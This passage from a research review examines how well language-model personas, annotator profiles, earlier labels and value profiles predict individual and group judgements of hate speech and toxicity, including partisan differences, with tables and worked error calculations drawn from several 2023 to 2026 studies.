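The same model can understate one political difference and overstate another. The gap between ratings of own-side and other-side headlines was almost two thirds smaller for Gemma than for the participants. Some participants also saw an AI system's verdict on each headline, such as "inaccurate" or "unverified", and liberals, moderates and conservatives reacted to these verdicts slightly differently. That difference explained about 0.2% of the variation left over after the experiment's other factors in the participants' ratings, but 0.8% in Gemma's.

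### Personas that differ too little

*Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (Giorgi, Cima and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger comparison, using about 136,000 labels from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. For each label, the researchers gave the annotator's profile to Solar, a 10.7-billion-parameter model, and had it label the same comment. The profile covered eight attributes, including ideology.

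They then compared each group of annotators with everyone else, separately for each kind of target. Their measure of bias looks at pairs of people who labelled the same comment differently:

intensity = (stricter − milder) / (stricter + milder)

Here "stricter" is the number of pairs in which the group's member gave the more severe label, and "milder" is the number in which the other person did. If 70 of 100 pairs agree, and the group's member is stricter in 20 and milder in 10, the intensity is 10/30, or 0.33. A second measure, prevalence, is the share of pairs that disagree, which is 0.30 in this example.

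Human groups differed significantly in 900 of 1,950 combinations of annotator group and target, while the model's personas did so in only 65. In the 36 combinations that were significant for both, the intensity of human and model bias was almost uncorrelated (−0.105). With 36 cases, the true correlation could plausibly lie between about −0.4 and 0.2, which still rules out a close match.

The differences that appeared were sometimes extreme. When the profile described a Christian, Solar judged hate against bisexual people much less strictly, with an intensity of −0.84. Solar agreed with the human labels in one case, where men were stricter than other annotators about hate against gay people, with an intensity of 0.74 in the human labels and 0.89 in Solar's.

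A few comments may have had a large influence on both the human and model results. A comment with 200 annotators produces 19,900 pairs and one with four produces six, so the corpus's small set of heavily annotated comments probably supplies most of the pairs. The study is also only indirect evidence about politics, because the correlation pools all eight attributes and none of the targets are political groups.

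### Personas that differ too much

In *From Self to Other*, Piot and Parapar (2026) used the same corpus and found the opposite problem for ideology. They dropped the "unsure" labels, took each group's majority answer, and measured how much the two groups agreed. They then had three models label the comments under a one-line instruction to adopt an identity, such as liberal or conservative. The table shows kappa between the two groups or personas.

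| Groups compared | People | Nemo 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals and conservatives | 0.812 | 0.328 | 0.209 | 0.395 |
| White and Black | 0.760 | 0.707 | 0.512 | 0.262 |
| Men and women | 0.649 | 0.678 | 0.258 | 0.135 |

Real liberals and conservatives mostly agreed, while the liberal and conservative personas disagreed about much of the material in all three models. The ideology figures rest on only 96 comments. Piot and Parapar recalculated them on random halves of the data and got nearly the same averages, but that is expected because random halves average out to the whole. If the labels were fairly evenly split, each model's kappa would have a standard error of about 0.1. The difference between the models and people is too large to be chance, but the ranking of the three models is uncertain.

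Differences between the models are a likelier reason than prompt length for why these personas differed so much and Solar's so little. A trait might have more influence on its own than as one of eight, but when Giorgi and colleagues listed fewer attributes, Solar's labels moved closer to those it gave without a persona, with kappa rising from 0.72 to 0.81.

Low agreement between two personas could come from either one, so it helps to compare each with real annotators. Llama's liberal persona agreed with real conservatives' labels at 0.502, but its conservative persona agreed with real liberals' labels at only 0.169, and with the majority of all annotators at 0.148. Since real liberals and conservatives usually gave the same answer, a realistic conservative persona should have matched both fairly well. Much of the exaggerated disagreement between the personas therefore seems to come from the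 conservative persona, whose labels matched real annotators poorly.

Personas can also disagree with each other by a realistic amount and still fail to match people's labels. For race, gender, religion and sexuality, Nemo's personas agreed with each other about as much as the human groups did, and Piot and Parapar suggest that Nemo may be the best calibrated choice for preserving group differences. But when they compared the same kinds of persona with people's labels, kappa was between −0.10 and −0.02, no better than chance.

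Piot and Parapar also tested whether personas react differently when a comment attacks their own group. When one did, agreement with outsiders rose by 0.195 for Black annotators and fell by 0.205 for White ones. For Llama's Black and White personas, it rose by 0.080 and 0.086. We can't tell from a change in agreement whether a group became stricter or milder. The test left out ideology because the corpus doesn't mark political groups as targets, so it can't confirm or refute the partisan pattern in the Reddit posts.

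### Judging from the other side's viewpoint

Llama came much closer to people when Piot and Parapar asked each persona about the other side's view instead of its own. They asked the liberal persona whether conservatives would consider the comment hate speech, and the conservative persona whether liberals would. Kappa between the two sets of answers rose from 0.209 to 0.710, compared with 0.812 for people.

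Nearly all the improvement in matching real labels came from the conservative persona, whose agreement with liberals rose from 0.169 to 0.462. The liberal persona's agreement with conservatives barely changed, from 0.502 to 0.509. The two personas were far apart, which does not fit Piot and Parapar's suggestion that a persona asked for its own view may project the model's default judgement, since that would make them alike. The new question may instead have stopped the model from producing a caricature of a conservative.

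It can also erase real differences. The model's answers about men and women agreed at 0.861, while real men and women agreed at only 0.649. Piot and Parapar warn that such high agreement may reflect flattened differences rather than greater accuracy. The new question did not consistently help Nemo or Qwen.

Human predictions are a more realistic standard for this task than perfect accuracy. In *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* (2023), Democrats, Republicans and independents predicted what the other two groups would find offensive. Each example had 20 annotators, with at least six from each group. *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (2024) reports that independents predicted each party's answers better than the opposing party did. Independents also agreed with each other more when predicting either party's reactions than when giving their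 own, so people may share simplified pictures of partisans too. A model that predicted conservatives' labels as well as independents do would be useful, but the corpus that Piot and Parapar used has no human predictions for comparison.

### Too far apart between parties, too alike within them

*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) found that survey respondents simulated with personas were more polarized between the parties than the real public, but less varied within each party. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly found that partisan personas made models' endorsement of political messages markedly more polarized, especially for messages that used persuasion techniques. Both studies concern opinions, but personas could distort labels in the same way.

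A persona that always gives its party's most common answer would produce both errors. Suppose 55% of liberals and 45% of conservatives would call a post hateful. The liberal persona would always label it hateful and the conservative persona never would, turning a gap of 10 percentage points into one of 100. If the shares were 70% and 60%, both personas would always label it hateful and the gap would disappear. In either case, the labels would not show the disagreement within each party.

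The content of the persona matters as well. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) built simulated social media users from American survey data and asked how warmly they felt towards each party. With full partisan descriptions, the gap in warmth between the parties was larger than in the survey. Removing only the description of how the person felt about the two parties made the gap match the survey's, and removing more political details made it too small. A researcher could tune a labelling persona in the same way, but would need real partisans' labels to compare it against.

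Giving each simulated person stable differences from others in the same party helped restore the missing variety in the survey simulations, but making answers more random did not.

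## Why does affiliation help more with group averages than with individuals?

Affiliation can help predict the average of 50 people's labels even when it is almost useless for predicting one person's label. Individual quirks largely cancel out in an average, but a difference between liberals and conservatives remains. Experiments with other attributes have found larger gains for averages than for individuals, which fits this explanation. However, much of the improvement seems to come from averaging many varied answers, which requires no knowledge of the groups.

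### Baseline, shift and individual variation

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, divide a person's judgment of a text into three parts:

label = baseline + shift + individual variation

An annotator's label is 1 if they call the text offensive and 0 if not. It can be written as the sum of a baseline, a shift and individual variation. The baseline is the share of a broad pool of people who would call the text offensive. The shift is how much higher or lower that share is among people with the annotator's background, and it can vary from text to text. Individual variation is whatever remains. It averages zero among people with the same background, so a description of that background can't predict it.

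Averaging the labels of n people from one group divides the variance of the individual part by n, provided that their quirks are independent, and leaves the shift intact. If σ² is the variance of the individual part, a prediction of the group's average has this expected squared error:

error = (error in baseline + shift)² + σ²/n

Suppose half the annotators in a pool are liberal and half are conservative. Liberals call a post toxic with probability 0.8 and conservatives with probability 0.7. With or without affiliation, the best yes-or-no guess for every annotator is "toxic", which is right 75% of the time. Knowing affiliation does slightly improve probability predictions. Predicting 0.75 for everyone gives an average squared error of 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. Predicting 0.8 for liberals and 0.7 for conservatives lowers it to (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) / 2 = 0.185.

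When predicting the average for a group of 50 people, individual variation adds only 0.185/50 = 0.0037 to the expected squared error. Predicting 0.75 for each group misses its true rate by 0.05, which adds 0.05² = 0.0025, for a total of 0.0062. Using affiliation removes that 0.0025, which is 40% of the total.

| People averaged per group | Error without affiliation | Error with affiliation | Reduction |
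|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1875 | 0.1850 | 1% |
| 5 | 0.0395 | 0.0370 | 6% |
| 50 | 0.0062 | 0.0037 | 40% |
| 500 | 0.0029 | 0.0004 | 87% |

The improvement is 0.0025 in every row, so averaging makes it easier to see without making it larger. Affiliation also doesn't improve a prediction for the whole pool, because the two shifts cancel and 0.75 is already correct.

A wrong shift also raises the error much more for averages than for individuals. If a model exaggerated the party gap and predicted 0.9 for liberals and 0.6 for conservatives, its error for individuals would be 0.195, only 4% higher than without affiliation. Its error for averages of 50 would more than double, to 0.0137.

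### How much variation background explains

Wang and colleagues estimated how much of the disagreement about each text a single attribute, such as age or gender, explains. They used three datasets: D3CODE (offensiveness judgments from 21 countries), POPQUORN, and DICES (safety ratings of chatbot conversations). No attribute explained more than 6.2% of the variation in D3CODE, 2.6% in POPQUORN or 1.7% in DICES. Overall agreement was between 63% and 71%, and two annotators from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups.

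These figures support the objection that predicting individuals from their groups commits the ecological fallacy, but they don't rule out sizeable differences between groups. If 62.5% of one group and 37.5% of an equally large one call a text offensive, group membership explains only about 6% of the variation in labels. In the example with liberals and conservatives, it explains 1.3%.

None of the three datasets records annotators' political affiliation. D3CODE records region, country, age, gender and socioeconomic status, and the other two record gender, race, age and education. Party could explain more than any of these traits when annotators label a post about abortion, and less when they label a rude email, so any conclusion about affiliation drawn from these datasets is an inference.

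### Results for individuals, groups and populations

Wang and colleagues prompted nine models, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and open models with up to 122 billion parameters. They also trained four smaller models on the datasets. Each model worked in three versions:

- The **blind** version received only the text. It estimated what share of a broad pool would find the text offensive, then gave a yes-or-no label.
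- The **profile** version also received the annotator's background. Besides the estimate and the label, it stated whether people like the annotator would find the text more offensive than the pool, less offensive or neither.
- The **reasoning** version received the same profile, but first wrote a short passage on how the text might strike someone with that background.

For groups and populations, the researchers averaged the yes-or-no labels and compared the result with the average human label. Accuracy in the table gives equal weight to offensive and inoffensive texts.

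| | Prompted: blind | Profile | Reasoning | Trained: blind | Profile | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, individuals | 0.587 | 0.589 | 0.588 | 0.583 | 0.580 | 0.565 |
| Accuracy, groups | 0.630 | 0.636 | 0.639 | 0.631 | 0.629 | 0.628 |
| Accuracy, population | 0.673 | 0.680 | 0.690 | 0.684 | 0.673 | 0.686 |
| Squared error, groups | 0.263 | 0.230 | 0.235 | 0.198 | 0.179 | 0.181 |
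| Squared error, population | 0.191 | 0.132 | 0.128 | 0.120 | 0.095 | 0.075 |

Profiles made almost no difference for individuals, and the trained models did slightly worse with profiles than without. With profiles, squared error fell for groups and fell further for the population. Wang and colleagues conclude that individual variation had hidden a real benefit.

Their formula can't explain the whole pattern. The σ²/n term is the same for a blind model and an informed one, so it drops out when we subtract one error from the other. Yet for prompted models with reasoning, the reduction in error grew from 0.028 for groups to 0.063 for the population, even though the shifts of different groups should mostly cancel across the population. Wang and colleagues argue that profiles improve the baseline as well as the shift.

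### What reasoning about the annotator adds

With only a profile, models answered "neither" for the vast majority of annotators. The written passage led them to choose a direction more often, and their choices matched the groups' general tendencies better than the choices they made with the other two versions.

One post in D3CODE targeted Canadians, and 43% of annotators, including a Canadian woman, found it offensive. The blind version of a trained Qwen model estimated the share at 10% and labelled the post inoffensive. The profile version estimated 30%, predicted no shift and gave the same wrong label. The reasoning version estimated 40%, inferred that a Canadian might be more sensitive to the post, and labelled it offensive. It also suggested that women are more sensitive to certain kinds of offence, which Wang and colleagues flag as a possible stereotype.

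In prompted models, the passage also made the estimate for the pool vary less between annotators, probably because the answer now gave the annotator's own reaction separately.

The evidence that models can detect how a particular text affects a particular group is weak. Only the prompted reasoning version detected such effects better than chance, by less than 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. For groups, where detecting these effects should help most, reasoning gave a slightly higher squared error than the profile alone.

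Wang and colleagues also replaced two models' predicted shifts on POPQUORN with shifts from randomly chosen texts. This improved predictions for individuals in three of four comparisons but increased squared error for groups in three of four. The models' own shifts may therefore contain a little information about groups, but not enough to help reliably.

### Knowledge of groups or averaged errors

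The blind models had a disadvantage at the population level. Wang and colleagues report using greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, so a blind model should give nearly the same label for every annotator of a text. The average of its labels is then close to 0 or 1, even if the annotators are divided.

Suppose 40% of people find a text offensive. A model that is given no annotator profiles and always answers "no" predicts a share of 0, for a squared error of 0.16. If adding varied profiles changes 30% of its answers to "yes", it predicts 0.3, for a squared error of 0.01. The profiles improve this estimate even if every "yes" is for someone who did not find the text offensive.

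The paper's other results suggest that this happened. When the blind prompted models estimated the population share directly, their squared error was 0.065, about half the 0.128 that the reasoning version achieved by averaging labels. For trained models, the error was 0.045 with direct estimates and 0.075 with averaged labels. A researcher who wants the population's view would do better to ask a model for the percentage, without any profiles, than to average simulated annotators.

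BERT, a small, older language model that Wang and colleagues trained on individual labels, provides an even clearer comparison. When they averaged its yes-or-no labels, adding descriptions of the annotators reduced the error from 0.120 to 0.088. When they used its probabilities instead, the error was 0.029 without the descriptions and 0.030 with them, so the descriptions no longer helped once the model could output values between yes and no.

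Profiles improved the larger models' direct estimates. For prompted models with reasoning, profiles reduced the error from 0.065 to 0.050 when the researchers averaged the estimates for all the annotators of a text. Without averaging, the error fell from 0.067 to 0.059, which was not statistically significant. About half the gain appeared only after averaging.

Some of the rest may come from a general correction, since any reminder that people differ might make a model less likely to assume agreement. For 37.1% of texts, blind models estimated that fewer than 10% of people would be offended. The reasoning version gave estimates that low for 25.6% of texts, and the human data had rates that low for 16.8%.

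### Controls that could separate the explanations

Shuffling profiles among the people who rated a text is the obvious way to test whether the profiles help, but it works only for group averages. The model still receives the same set of prompts and gives the same set of answers, so the population average can't change. Group averages can change, and a rise in their errors would show that the correct profiles had contained useful information.

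For the population, the control should replace the profiles with an equal number of prompts that vary in irrelevant ways, such as paraphrases. If the average of the answers to these prompts were just as accurate, the gain would not depend on knowing anything about the annotators. Wang and colleagues report neither control.

In *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, Cai and Zafarani (2026) did shuffle profiles, but for classifiers trained to predict individual labels in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. They tested two kinds of classifier with two ways of splitting the data, and scored each combination by AUC, which measures ranking (50 is chance, 100 is perfect). In one combination, adding real profiles raised the score from 64.7 to 66.0, while adding shuffled ones lowered it to 64.5. In the other three, real profiles changed the score by less than 0.2. Real profiles beat shuffled ones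 in all four, but in two of them only because the shuffled profiles lowered the score.

The clear gain came from test comments that sharply divided their annotators. In another test, Cai and Zafarani paired annotators who had given the same comment opposite labels, and checked whether a model assigned a higher probability of a "hateful" label to the one who had called it hateful. It did so more often with real profiles than with shuffled ones. This is good evidence that a trained model can learn something about who will object to a comment. It doesn't show that a prompted model can predict this without such training. It also doesn't show how much politics contributes, because the profiles combined several attributes.

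*Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with irrelevant details about an imaginary annotator, namely height, zodiac sign, house number, favourite colour and favourite pleasure. These details changed the models' ratings substantially, sometimes more than real attributes did, but not in a consistent direction. Averaging would cancel changes like these. The study measured only how far the ratings moved, so we don't know whether an average over zodiac signs would match people's ratings as well as an average over real profiles.

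Studies that compared models with groups have not consistently found gains either. The instruction-tuned models that Occhipinti and colleagues tested barely improved on average when given a group's name, even if scored only on whether their top answer was the group's most common one. Mehrotra and colleagues, who also estimate group averages, report that persona prompting often fails for the groups it is meant to represent.

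### Asking for a group's view directly

A model can also estimate a group's response directly, without simulating individuals. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) asked models and people what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find a comment toxic. They compared the answers with each group's own labels. Each of the 120 comments had about 55 labels from women, 54 from men and 15 from non-binary people.

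A single answer from the GPT models they highlight was more accurate than a single person's estimate, even when that person belonged to the group. For women's views, it was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own labels. Amin and colleagues explain this with a formula for the error of k averaged estimates:

error = bias² + γV + (1 − γ)V/k

Here V is the variance of one estimate and γ is the correlation between the errors of different estimates. Averaging shrinks only the last term. People's estimates vary widely, so one person's estimate is unreliable and a crowd's average is much better. A model gives nearly the same answer each time, so its V is low and its error is mostly bias. Combining models from different developers reduced errors modestly, while making one model's answers more random hardly helped.

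A model that is only as accurate as the average of three to five labels still makes large errors. On a comment that 70% of a group would call toxic, that average typically misses the true share by 20 to 26 percentage points. A model with errors of that size could easily miss a ten-point difference between liberals and conservatives, unless it erred in the same direction for both.

The advantage also depends on the group. On DICES, all 16 models that Amin and colleagues tested became less accurate as the target narrowed from college-educated people to college-educated women and then to college-educated Black or Latino women. Errors were also generally larger for smaller racial groups. But several models predicted the views of Gen Z men with no more than a high school education better than those of Gen Z as a whole.

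Longer reasoning sometimes made the estimates worse, which appears to conflict with Wang and colleagues' results. For a comment that included the phrase "MEN ARE TRASH", a Qwen model reasoned that non-binary people were not the comment's target and estimated that 42% of them would call it toxic, when 89% had. Amin and colleagues call this criterion drift, in which the model begins to judge whether a comment fits a definition of toxicity instead of estimating how people would react. They compared models that reasoned freely before answering, whereas Wang and colleagues asked for a few short passages, including one about how a broad pool of people would divide.

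Reasoning could also improve a model's accuracy just by lowering its estimates. A smaller Qwen model had overestimated toxicity, with an average of 79% when the true figure was 63%. Its estimates became lower and more accurate with reasoning, but this could have happened without any better information about non-binary people.

A model that only predicts which comments most people dislike can still estimate each group's average fairly well. To test whether a model also predicts how groups differ, Amin and colleagues subtracted its estimate for one group from its estimate for another, and correlated the result with the real difference across comments. A model that gave both groups the same estimate would show no correlation.

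| | Women and men | Men and non-binary people |
|---|---|---|
| People estimating their own group's view | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 0.34 | Similar to people |
| Qwen3 32B, with reasoning | 0.31 | 0.07 |

The best models did about as well as people at estimating differences between women and men, but most models did worse than people on differences between men and non-binary people, several of them significantly. More reasoning didn't reliably help. GPT-5.1's correlation for women and men fell to 0.20 at its highest reasoning setting. None of these correlations is high, but sampling noise limits how high they can be. With about 55 people per group, the measured difference on a comment that 70% call toxic has a standard error of around nine percentage points, so even perfect estimates would not reach a correlation of 1.

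Amin and colleagues warn against extending their conclusions to more contested subjects, such as political orientation, without new tests. Their subtraction would suit politics because it removes any general tendency to call posts toxic and leaves only the predicted gap between liberals and conservatives. The heavily annotated reference comments in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus would be a reasonable place to test it.

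## Do an annotator's past labels or stated values work better than affiliation?

One earlier toxicity label from a person helps a model predict that person's next label more than knowing their politics does. In an opinion survey, knowing a person's ideology helps more than having four of their earlier answers but less than having eight. Contested labels on political posts may fall somewhere between these two cases, but both results come from one experiment, which had no separate analysis of such posts.

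### Politics compared with earlier answers

Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, trained Google's Gemma 2 9B to predict people's answers from different kinds of information about them. They trained a separate copy for each kind, using half of the people in a dataset, and tested it on the other half. Two of their large datasets record politics: a US opinion survey and a sample of Kumar and colleagues' toxicity ratings, which they reduced to two answers. They measured how much each kind of information raised the log-probability of a person's real answer:

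information = average log p(answer | text, person) − average log p(answer | text)

The unit is the nat because the logarithms are natural. A gain of 0.091 nats means the model typically gave the real answer about 1.10 times (e^0.091) the probability it gave before.

| What the model knew about the person | Survey accuracy | Survey information | Toxicity accuracy | Toxicity information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
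| Nothing | 52.0% | 0 | 70.5% | 0 |
| Political ideology or affiliation | 59.2% | 0.091 | 70.7% | 0.001 |
| All background attributes | 61.0% | 0.128 | 70.7% | 0.003 |
| One earlier answer | 53.9% | 0.023 | 71.6% | 0.016 |
| Up to 4 earlier answers | 58.0% | 0.081 | 74.1% | 0.047 |
| Up to 8 earlier answers | 60.0% | 0.117 | 75.5% | 0.069 |
| Up to 32 earlier answers | 62.3% | 0.158 | 76.3% | 0.079 |
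| Value profile | 60.3% | 0.117 | 74.8% | 0.060 |

Affiliation raised accuracy on toxicity by 0.2 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. Liberals and conservatives flag these comments at almost the same rate, so affiliation could still help on posts where they differ.

The toxicity data include 18 background attributes, one of which is the importance of religion. All 18 together added less information than that one did alone (0.010 nats). The irrelevant attributes seem to have made the relevant one harder to use. Similarly, Kamruzzaman and colleagues' models did better with short profiles than with full ones.

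Earlier labels may help with toxicity mainly by showing how strict someone is. A person who called seven of eight comments toxic will probably flag the next one too. The comparison did not include a model given only the share of comments each person had flagged, so it is unclear how much of the gain that share alone could provide.

### Why an identifier works better than a description

Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, investigated what a model learns when training data include annotators' attributes. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 147,297 labels from 2,614 annotators, covering intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, sentiment and the safety of chatbot conversations. The model received one of four inputs:

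- the text alone
- the text with the annotator's age, gender, race and education
- the text with an arbitrary number identifying the annotator
- the text with both the attributes and the number

An annotator's ID number means nothing by itself, so a model can use it only by learning from the same person's other labels. With demographic attributes, the model could also learn about groups, such as how older women tend to rate offensiveness.

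On new texts labelled by annotators seen in training, attributes improved the model's predictions, but the annotator's ID number improved them much more. Using both worked about as well as using the ID number alone. Neither input helped noticeably with annotators who were absent from the training data. That was inevitable for the ID number, but the attributes should have helped if the model had learned how groups differ.

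The gains for familiar annotators came mostly from people with a unique combination of attributes. The offensiveness data include only one Black man in his sixties with a college degree, so that description identifies him as well as an ID number would. For people with common profiles, such as the 86 White women in their fifties with some college education in the sentiment data, attributes brought no consistent or substantial gain. Orlikowski and colleagues mention that people with rare profiles may instead have had experiences that shape their labels more strongly, but that would not explain why attributes failed to help with new annotators.

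The experiment did not include politics. Adding party to a profile would make more combinations of attributes unique, so a higher score for annotators the model had already seen would not show that it had learned anything about Republicans. Researchers would need to test the model on new annotators, or use party as the only attribute.

Identifiers don't always work better than background information. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, used Kumar and colleagues' data and found that background information, including political stance, improved predictions of individual ratings, while adding identifiers made predictions worse than using the text alone. There may have been too little data per person for a model to learn much from identifiers. Most of Kumar and colleagues' annotators gave about 20 labels each, while those in the five datasets of Orlikowski and colleagues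 gave roughly 40 to 350.

### Earlier labels in the prompt

A model can also use a person's earlier labels, given in the prompt, which works for people absent from its training data. Sorensen and Choi (2025), in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*, used this approach to win both tasks in the 2025 Learning With Disagreements competition. Their prompt gives the task and the annotator's background, then as many of that person's labelled texts as fit into 3,000 tokens, then the new text. About 16 examples fitted for irony and about 30 for the other tasks.

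They first trained Gemma 3 12B on more than 40 other datasets in this format, then on the competition's own data. The table shows the results when they left out part of the prompt. Irony and inference are scored by error rate, and the other two by distance from the person's answer, so lower is better for all four.

| | Irony | Sarcasm | Paraphrase | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 0.289 | 0.156 | 0.119 | 0.270 |
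| No background information | 0.295 | 0.156 | 0.122 | 0.268 |
| Only one earlier label | 0.305 | 0.185 | 0.216 | 0.321 |
| Always the most frequent answer | 0.316 | 0.239 | 0.362 | 0.345 |

Leaving out the background information made a significant difference only for irony, and that difference was small. Leaving out all but one earlier label made predictions of individuals' labels significantly worse on every task. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, also found that including an annotator's earlier labels in the prompt is an effective way to predict that person's answers, and their team came second.

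On the irony task, the same model given examples but neither stage of training had an error rate of 0.336, which is worse than always giving the most frequent answer. Adding a few of someone's labels to an ordinary prompt may therefore help little on a hard task. None of the four tasks was political.

Past labels also predict some people better than others. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 15 algorithms on 46 datasets, using people's ratings but no background information about them. The more often a person disagreed with other annotators about the same texts, the worse the algorithms predicted that person's ratings.

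If most annotators in a pool are liberal, this could make predictions less accurate for conservatives on posts that divide the parties. However, the study did not compare political groups, and careless annotators would produce the same pattern because they disagree with other annotators and are hard to predict.

Lowmanstone and colleagues found that predictions were not significantly worse for people who had given fewer labels, and they suggest that people can share little data without receiving worse predictions. Sorensen and colleagues' results count against this, because their predictions of toxicity labels improved steadily as the model saw more of each person's history. Their comparison is more convincing because it varied the amount of history for the same people. Lowmanstone and colleagues compared different people, who may also differ in how carefully or consistently they label.

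### Value profiles

A value profile is a short written description of the values that might explain a person's ratings. Sorensen and colleagues gave a language model some of a person's ratings and asked it to list the person's general beliefs, allowing it to speculate. A second model then used the list to predict the person's other ratings, without seeing the ratings given to the first. Profiles for the toxicity data include phrases such as "Profanity tolerance" and "Discomfort with stereotyping".

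Profiles kept 76% of the information in up to 32 earlier toxicity labels and 74% of the information in up to 32 earlier survey answers. For predicting toxicity labels, profiles were far more informative than all the background attributes together (0.060 nats compared with 0.003). For predicting survey answers, the attributes were slightly more informative (0.128 nats compared with 0.117), mainly because they included ideology and party. Combining profiles with attributes raised the survey figure to 0.158 nats, the same as using the earlier answers themselves, but did not improve toxicity predictions.

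How much a profile helps depends heavily on which model writes it. On toxicity, profiles by Gemini 1.5 Pro provided 0.060 nats of information, compared with 0.026 for the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 and 0.014 for the 9-billion-parameter version. On chatbot safety, predictions were worse with profiles by either Gemma model than with no information about the person.

These profiles are inferred from an annotator's past labels, so they can't be made without those labels. Asking people about their values would avoid this problem. Sorensen and colleagues recommend doing so, but they did not test it with real annotators. Their closest test used a dataset of moral judgements in which each "annotator" is a value, right or duty. Naming the value, right or duty provided 0.358 nats of information, compared with 0.305 from 32 examples. Real people hold many values and may not describe them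 accurately, so their labels would probably be harder to predict from what they say they value.

Asking annotators about their beliefs might still work better than using their affiliation, as Sap and colleagues' questionnaire about racist beliefs did for anti-Black posts. But the questions have to suit the task, and attitudes to race may be a poor guide to how someone reads a post on abortion.

Sorensen and colleagues also sorted people into clusters with one shared profile each. On the survey, one cluster consisted almost entirely of conservatives and another mostly of liberals, although the method never used anyone's stated ideology. Two clusters provided 0.088 nats of information, nearly as much as ideology itself. On toxicity, two clusters provided none, but four provided 0.029 nats, almost three times as much as the best single attribute. Since affiliation provided almost no information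 on toxicity, the four clusters can't simply be political camps.

### Learned representations of background

A network can represent a person's attributes as a list of numbers, rather than a description in words, and adjust those numbers during training. Zhang and Çöltekin do this by making the numbers more similar for annotators who gave the same text the same label and less similar for those who disagreed. Removing this step lowered F1 by 0.044 on hate speech and 0.011 on toxicity.

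To see which attributes mattered, they examined each annotator's 50 nearest neighbours in the learned representation. On hate speech, 41.5% of the neighbours shared the annotator's political ideology, compared with 16.2% expected by chance. On toxicity, the figures were 79.4% and 34.7%. Education clustered more strongly than politics in both datasets. Because the network receives these attributes as inputs, a network trained on shuffled labels would be a fairer comparison than chance.

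The gain from background information also depends heavily on the baseline. On hate speech, a text-only network scored 0.415 using Sentence-BERT to represent the text and 0.702 using RoBERTa. With RoBERTa, adding background through the new method raised the score only to 0.710, a difference well within the variation between runs. The text-only networks also learned from majority labels, which put them at a disadvantage in predicting individuals' labels.

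On toxicity, even the best score is close to what a trivial rule would achieve. About 45% of the test labels were "toxic", so a model that called every comment toxic would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.45:

F1 = 2 × 0.45 × 1 / (0.45 + 1) ≈ 0.62

The network with a separate layer for each annotator scored 0.543, below this rule's score, and the new method scored 0.645. The hate speech result is stronger because the new method scored 0.725 there, while the same rule would score about 0.60.

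The F1 scores for toxicity also differed by political group, at 0.679 for conservatives, 0.641 for independents and 0.620 for liberals. The higher score for conservatives doesn't necessarily mean the network predicted their judgments better, because F1 tends to be higher for people who use the toxic label more often.

### When background information helps

Cai and Zafarani studied when background information about annotators helps a classifier. They split the Measuring Hate Speech corpus into training and test sets in 1,400 ways, and compared a text-only classifier with one that also received annotators' attributes. The attributes helped more when annotators disagreed less about the training comments (a correlation of −0.32 between disagreement and gain) and more about the test comments (0.26). Gains also tended to be larger with more training data and more overlap between the annotator profiles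 in the two sets.

When the researchers removed the middle answer, "unclear", disagreement in the test set was no longer associated with the gain (0.01). Projects that reduce contested labels to yes or no may therefore discard the cases in which an annotator's background is most informative. These are correlations, and the main factors together explained only 19% of the variation in the gain.

Cai and Zafarani then built a classifier that relies on background mainly when the text leaves it unsure:

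final scores = text-only scores + α × background correction

α = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u − τ)/T))

u is the entropy of the text-only prediction, from 0 for certainty to 1 for an even split. τ sets the entropy around which the correction switches on, and T sets how sharply it does so. With the settings used for one model (τ = 0.55 and T = 0.08), a text-only prediction of 50% gives an α of almost 1, so the correction applies almost in full. A prediction of 95% gives an α of about 0.04, so background has little effect.

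The method raised AUC from 87.1 to 87.4 on the hate speech corpus, where it was tested on annotators who were not in the training data. It raised AUC from 71.6 to 75.7 on offensiveness ratings from POPQUORN. This larger gain is harder to interpret because the same annotators appear in the training and test data, and Orlikowski and colleagues showed that attributes can then serve to identify individual annotators. Adding attributes to the prompts of three models without further training lowered AUC in five of six comparisons.

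The gains were largest on disputed comments, and the correction sometimes hurt on undisputed ones. But applying the correction equally to every comment gave a slightly higher AUC on the hate speech corpus (87.5), so the improvement did not come from selectivity. The study did not test political ideology separately, but selectivity could be harmful when correcting for it. A model can be confident about a post that divides the parties, and the correction would then be close to zero where affiliation matters most.

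### Adjusting scores towards an ideology

Xia, Tang and Li (2026), in *Ideology as a Problem*, proposed a way to move a model's answers towards an annotator's views without retraining the model. It applies to labels of "left", "center" or "right". Before answering, the model computes a score for each of these, z_L, z_C and z_R. The method reads the model's internal activity and calculates two numbers from it. One, s, sets the direction of the adjustment, and the other, g, which can't be negative, moves weight from the two sides to the center:

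new z_L = z_L − s − g/2

new z_C = z_C + μg

new z_R = z_R + μs − g/2

Training on labelled examples determines how to calculate s and g, and sets μ to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the original scores are 2, 1 and 1, which correspond to probabilities of 58% for "left" and 21% for each of the other two labels. With s = 1, g = 0.4 and μ = 0.5, the new scores are 0.8, 1.2 and 1.3. The probabilities become 24%, 36% and 40%, so the answer changes from "left" to "right".

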